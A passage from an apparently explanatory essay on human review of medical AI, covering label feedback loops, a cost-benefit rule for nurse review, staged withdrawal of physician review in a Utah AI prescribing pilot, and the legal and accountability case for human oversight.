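Suppose the model misses one early form of infection entirely. Working alone, the nurses recognise 80 of every 100 infants who have it. If the hospital retrained the model on the nurses' verdicts, most of these infants would be labelled "infected" and the model would learn to recognise this form.

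But the nurses now see the model's answer, "not infected", before they enter their own. Suppose they accept it 40% of the time, about as often as participants in the heart-sound trial accepted a wrong answer. The number of infants labelled "infected" falls to 0.6 × 80 = 48 out of 100, so a retrained model that gives the more common answer will still label these infants "not infected". The nurses will see the same wrong answer next year and produce the same labels, which makes the error permanent. They would have corrected it if the hospital had asked for their answers before showing them the model's. The model also looks more accurate than it is, because it now agrees with 52% of the labels for these infants instead of 20%.

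The damage is smaller if the model displays a probability and the nurses' labels move only part of the way towards it. Let p be the model's estimate for these infants, h the share that nurses working alone would call infected, and w the weight that the labels give to the model. After retraining,

new p = (1 − w)h + w × p.

With h at 0.8, w at 0.4 and a first estimate of zero, three rounds of retraining raise the estimate to 0.48, then 0.67, then 0.75, so the model learns what the nurses know, but with a delay. With w at 0.9, three rounds raise it to only 0.22. If the nurses lose the ability to recognise this form on their own, h falls and the estimate settles at the lower value.

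The problem is worst under deferral. When the model decides a case alone and the hospital records the model's answer as the label, w is 1 and retraining only reinforces the model's existing decisions. Blood tests don't solve this if the hospital tests only the infants the model flags.

A reserve of independently judged cases breaks the loop. The hospital picks a random share of infants, say 1 in 20. For each one, a nurse records her verdict before seeing the model's, and the laboratory tests a blood sample regardless of either verdict. The hospital uses part of the reserve for training, where it can give these labels extra weight, and keeps the rest only for testing. It adopts a retrained model only if that model does better than the old one on the test cases. For all other labels, the hospital's record of what the nurse had seen when she judged the case should include the model's answer.

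If the ward assesses 10,000 infants a year, a reserve of 1 in 20 will include only about five with a form of infection that affects 1% of infants. The hospital can add more of the cases it is worried about, as long as it records how likely each one was to be chosen.

The verdicts in the reserve are independent of the model's answer about that infant, but a nurse who has used the model for years may still have learned to judge as it does. The Polish doctors were also working without AI when they found fewer adenomas. So the hospital should keep some cases with known outcomes from before the model was introduced, and have nurses judge a few each year. If their scores fall on comparable old cases, the drop reflects a change in the nurses rather than in the infants.

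### When review pays for itself

Review is worth keeping, on grounds of accuracy, if the errors it catches are worth more than the right answers it spoils and the time it takes. For each case,

gain = e × c × L − (1 − e) × f × L − k.

Here e is the model's error rate, estimated from the reserve, L is the cost of an error, and k is the cost of a review. As before, c and f are the catch rate and false-override rate from planted-error tests.

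Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of cases, and a nurse who reviews every case corrects half of its errors but changes 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. An error costs $10,000 and a review costs $30. Per case, her corrections save $100, the errors she introduces cost $49, and her time costs $30, so the hospital gains $21. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, her corrections save $50 and the errors she introduces cost $49.50, so the hospital loses about $30 per case. Review loses money once the model's error rate falls below about 1.6%.

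| Situation | Gain per reviewed case |
|---|---|
| 2% error rate | $21 |
| 2% error rate, but the nurse catches only 40% of errors | $1 |
| 1% error rate | −$29.50 |
| 1% error rate, but spoiling a right answer costs only $1,000 | $15 |
| 1% error rate overall, reviewing only a risky fifth of cases with a 3% error rate | $71.50 |

The second row connects the rule to loss of skill by showing that a modest drop in the catch rate eliminates almost all of the gain. The fourth row describes a nurse whose mistakes are mostly needless blood tests. The last row requires the model's confidence to be a useful guide to its errors, but earlier tests found that it often isn't.

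Review may not be worthwhile even when errors are very serious. At a 1% error rate, this nurse catches 50 errors in 10,000 cases and creates 49.5 new ones, so review would pay for itself only if each error cost more than $600,000. Making her less likely to change right answers to wrong ones would help far more than assigning a higher cost to errors.

The rule so far assumes the model is working normally. If a fault makes it wrong half the time, the same nurse's review is worth about $2,445 per case. Even for a model that is normally wrong only 1% of the time, full review would be worth its cost if such faults affected more than about 1.2% of cases, or roughly four days a year, and nobody else would notice them. But an automated comparison of the model's answers with the nurses' independent verdicts in the reserve would probably reveal a fault this large within days, so the hospital can get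 much of the same protection by reviewing a sample.

### Withdrawing review in stages

In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health to let an AI issue new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

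A clean record limits how high the AI's true error rate could plausibly be. If that rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, 100 cases still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. So a clean record in 100 cases leaves error rates up to about 3% plausible, and a clean record in 500 leaves rates up to about 0.6%. This upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. These limits assume that the physician notices every error. If she notices only half, they double to about 6% and 1.2%.

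Whether that is enough depends on the cost of an error. With the hospital's figures, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 1.6%, so 100 error-free cases would not justify ending it, but 500 would. The wrong acne cream usually does much less harm than a missed infection. If an error costs $1,000 and everything else stays the same, that threshold rises to about 6.9%, and relaxing review after 100 patients looks reasonable. But a serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the first 500.

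The reviewer's job also changes from stage to stage. In the first, she can stop a bad prescription, but in the second the patient may already be using the treatment, so her review mostly measures the error rate. The weekly sample is meant to detect a rise in errors. With 20 prescriptions, it would include at least one error in about 64% of weeks if the error rate jumped to 5%. A hospital copying this design should restart the count after every major update to the model, because the clean record applies only to the old version. It should also decide in advance what would trigger a return to full review, and make sure that its staff still have the skill to do it.

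In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended that the state suspend an earlier pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The newest pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

Utah is drafting a law that would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that standard, only the first stage of the acne pilot has meaningful review. The draft would still allow systems without such review but would put them in separate classes.

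### Accountability, appeal and the law

A hospital may want a person to review decisions even when she doesn't make them more accurate, partly because patients and their families want somebody to be accountable for what happened. But a nurse who signs off on hundreds of answers she has little chance of correcting takes the blame for a system she doesn't control. Responsibility can also make her a worse reviewer. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that an expert who overrules an AI and is wrong has to defend the choice, so agreeing may feel safer.

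Responsibility can rest with an organisation instead. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. This applies whether or not a physician has reviewed the prescription.

Another reason to keep human review is the right to contest a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and challenge the result. Review on request takes little work because most people never ask for it, but it can correct only errors that people notice. A defendant knows that a court has detained him, but the parents of an infant wrongly cleared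 of illness have no reason to appeal until the child becomes ill. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision, and should look at the facts before rereading the model's answer.

The law may also require oversight directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risk and the setting, but the article does not generally require a person to decide every case afresh. EU lawmakers have postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

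Ben Green objects to duties of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the requirement makes flawed systems look safe, which lets agencies adopt them without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the human overseer instead of the people who chose the system. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works, and that they submit this evidence to public review.

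Defenders of oversight can point to the call screeners in Allegheny County, who made up for many of their faulty tool's errors, although these screeners had independent information and had learned the job without the tool. Defenders can also reply that Article 14 already accounts for the problem by naming automation bias, but this is a weaker answer because being aware of a bias does not remove it.

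In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that oversight is "important yet unreliable" but thinks its quality depends on relationships between people. For instance, a confident answer from an AI may stop a professional from asking a colleague, and users can do little about a badly designed system unless they work with its developers. This plausibly explains why some reviewers do better than others, but it is a theory, and Banks gives no measurements of errors caught.

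Green's objection is strongest against a requirement that a hospital can meet just by naming a reviewer. It is much weaker if the hospital publishes how many planted errors its nurses catch, how many right answers they change to wrong ones, and which reviews it keeps for reasons other than accuracy. In the example with a 1% error rate, those other reasons would have to be worth about $30 a case to justify the review.
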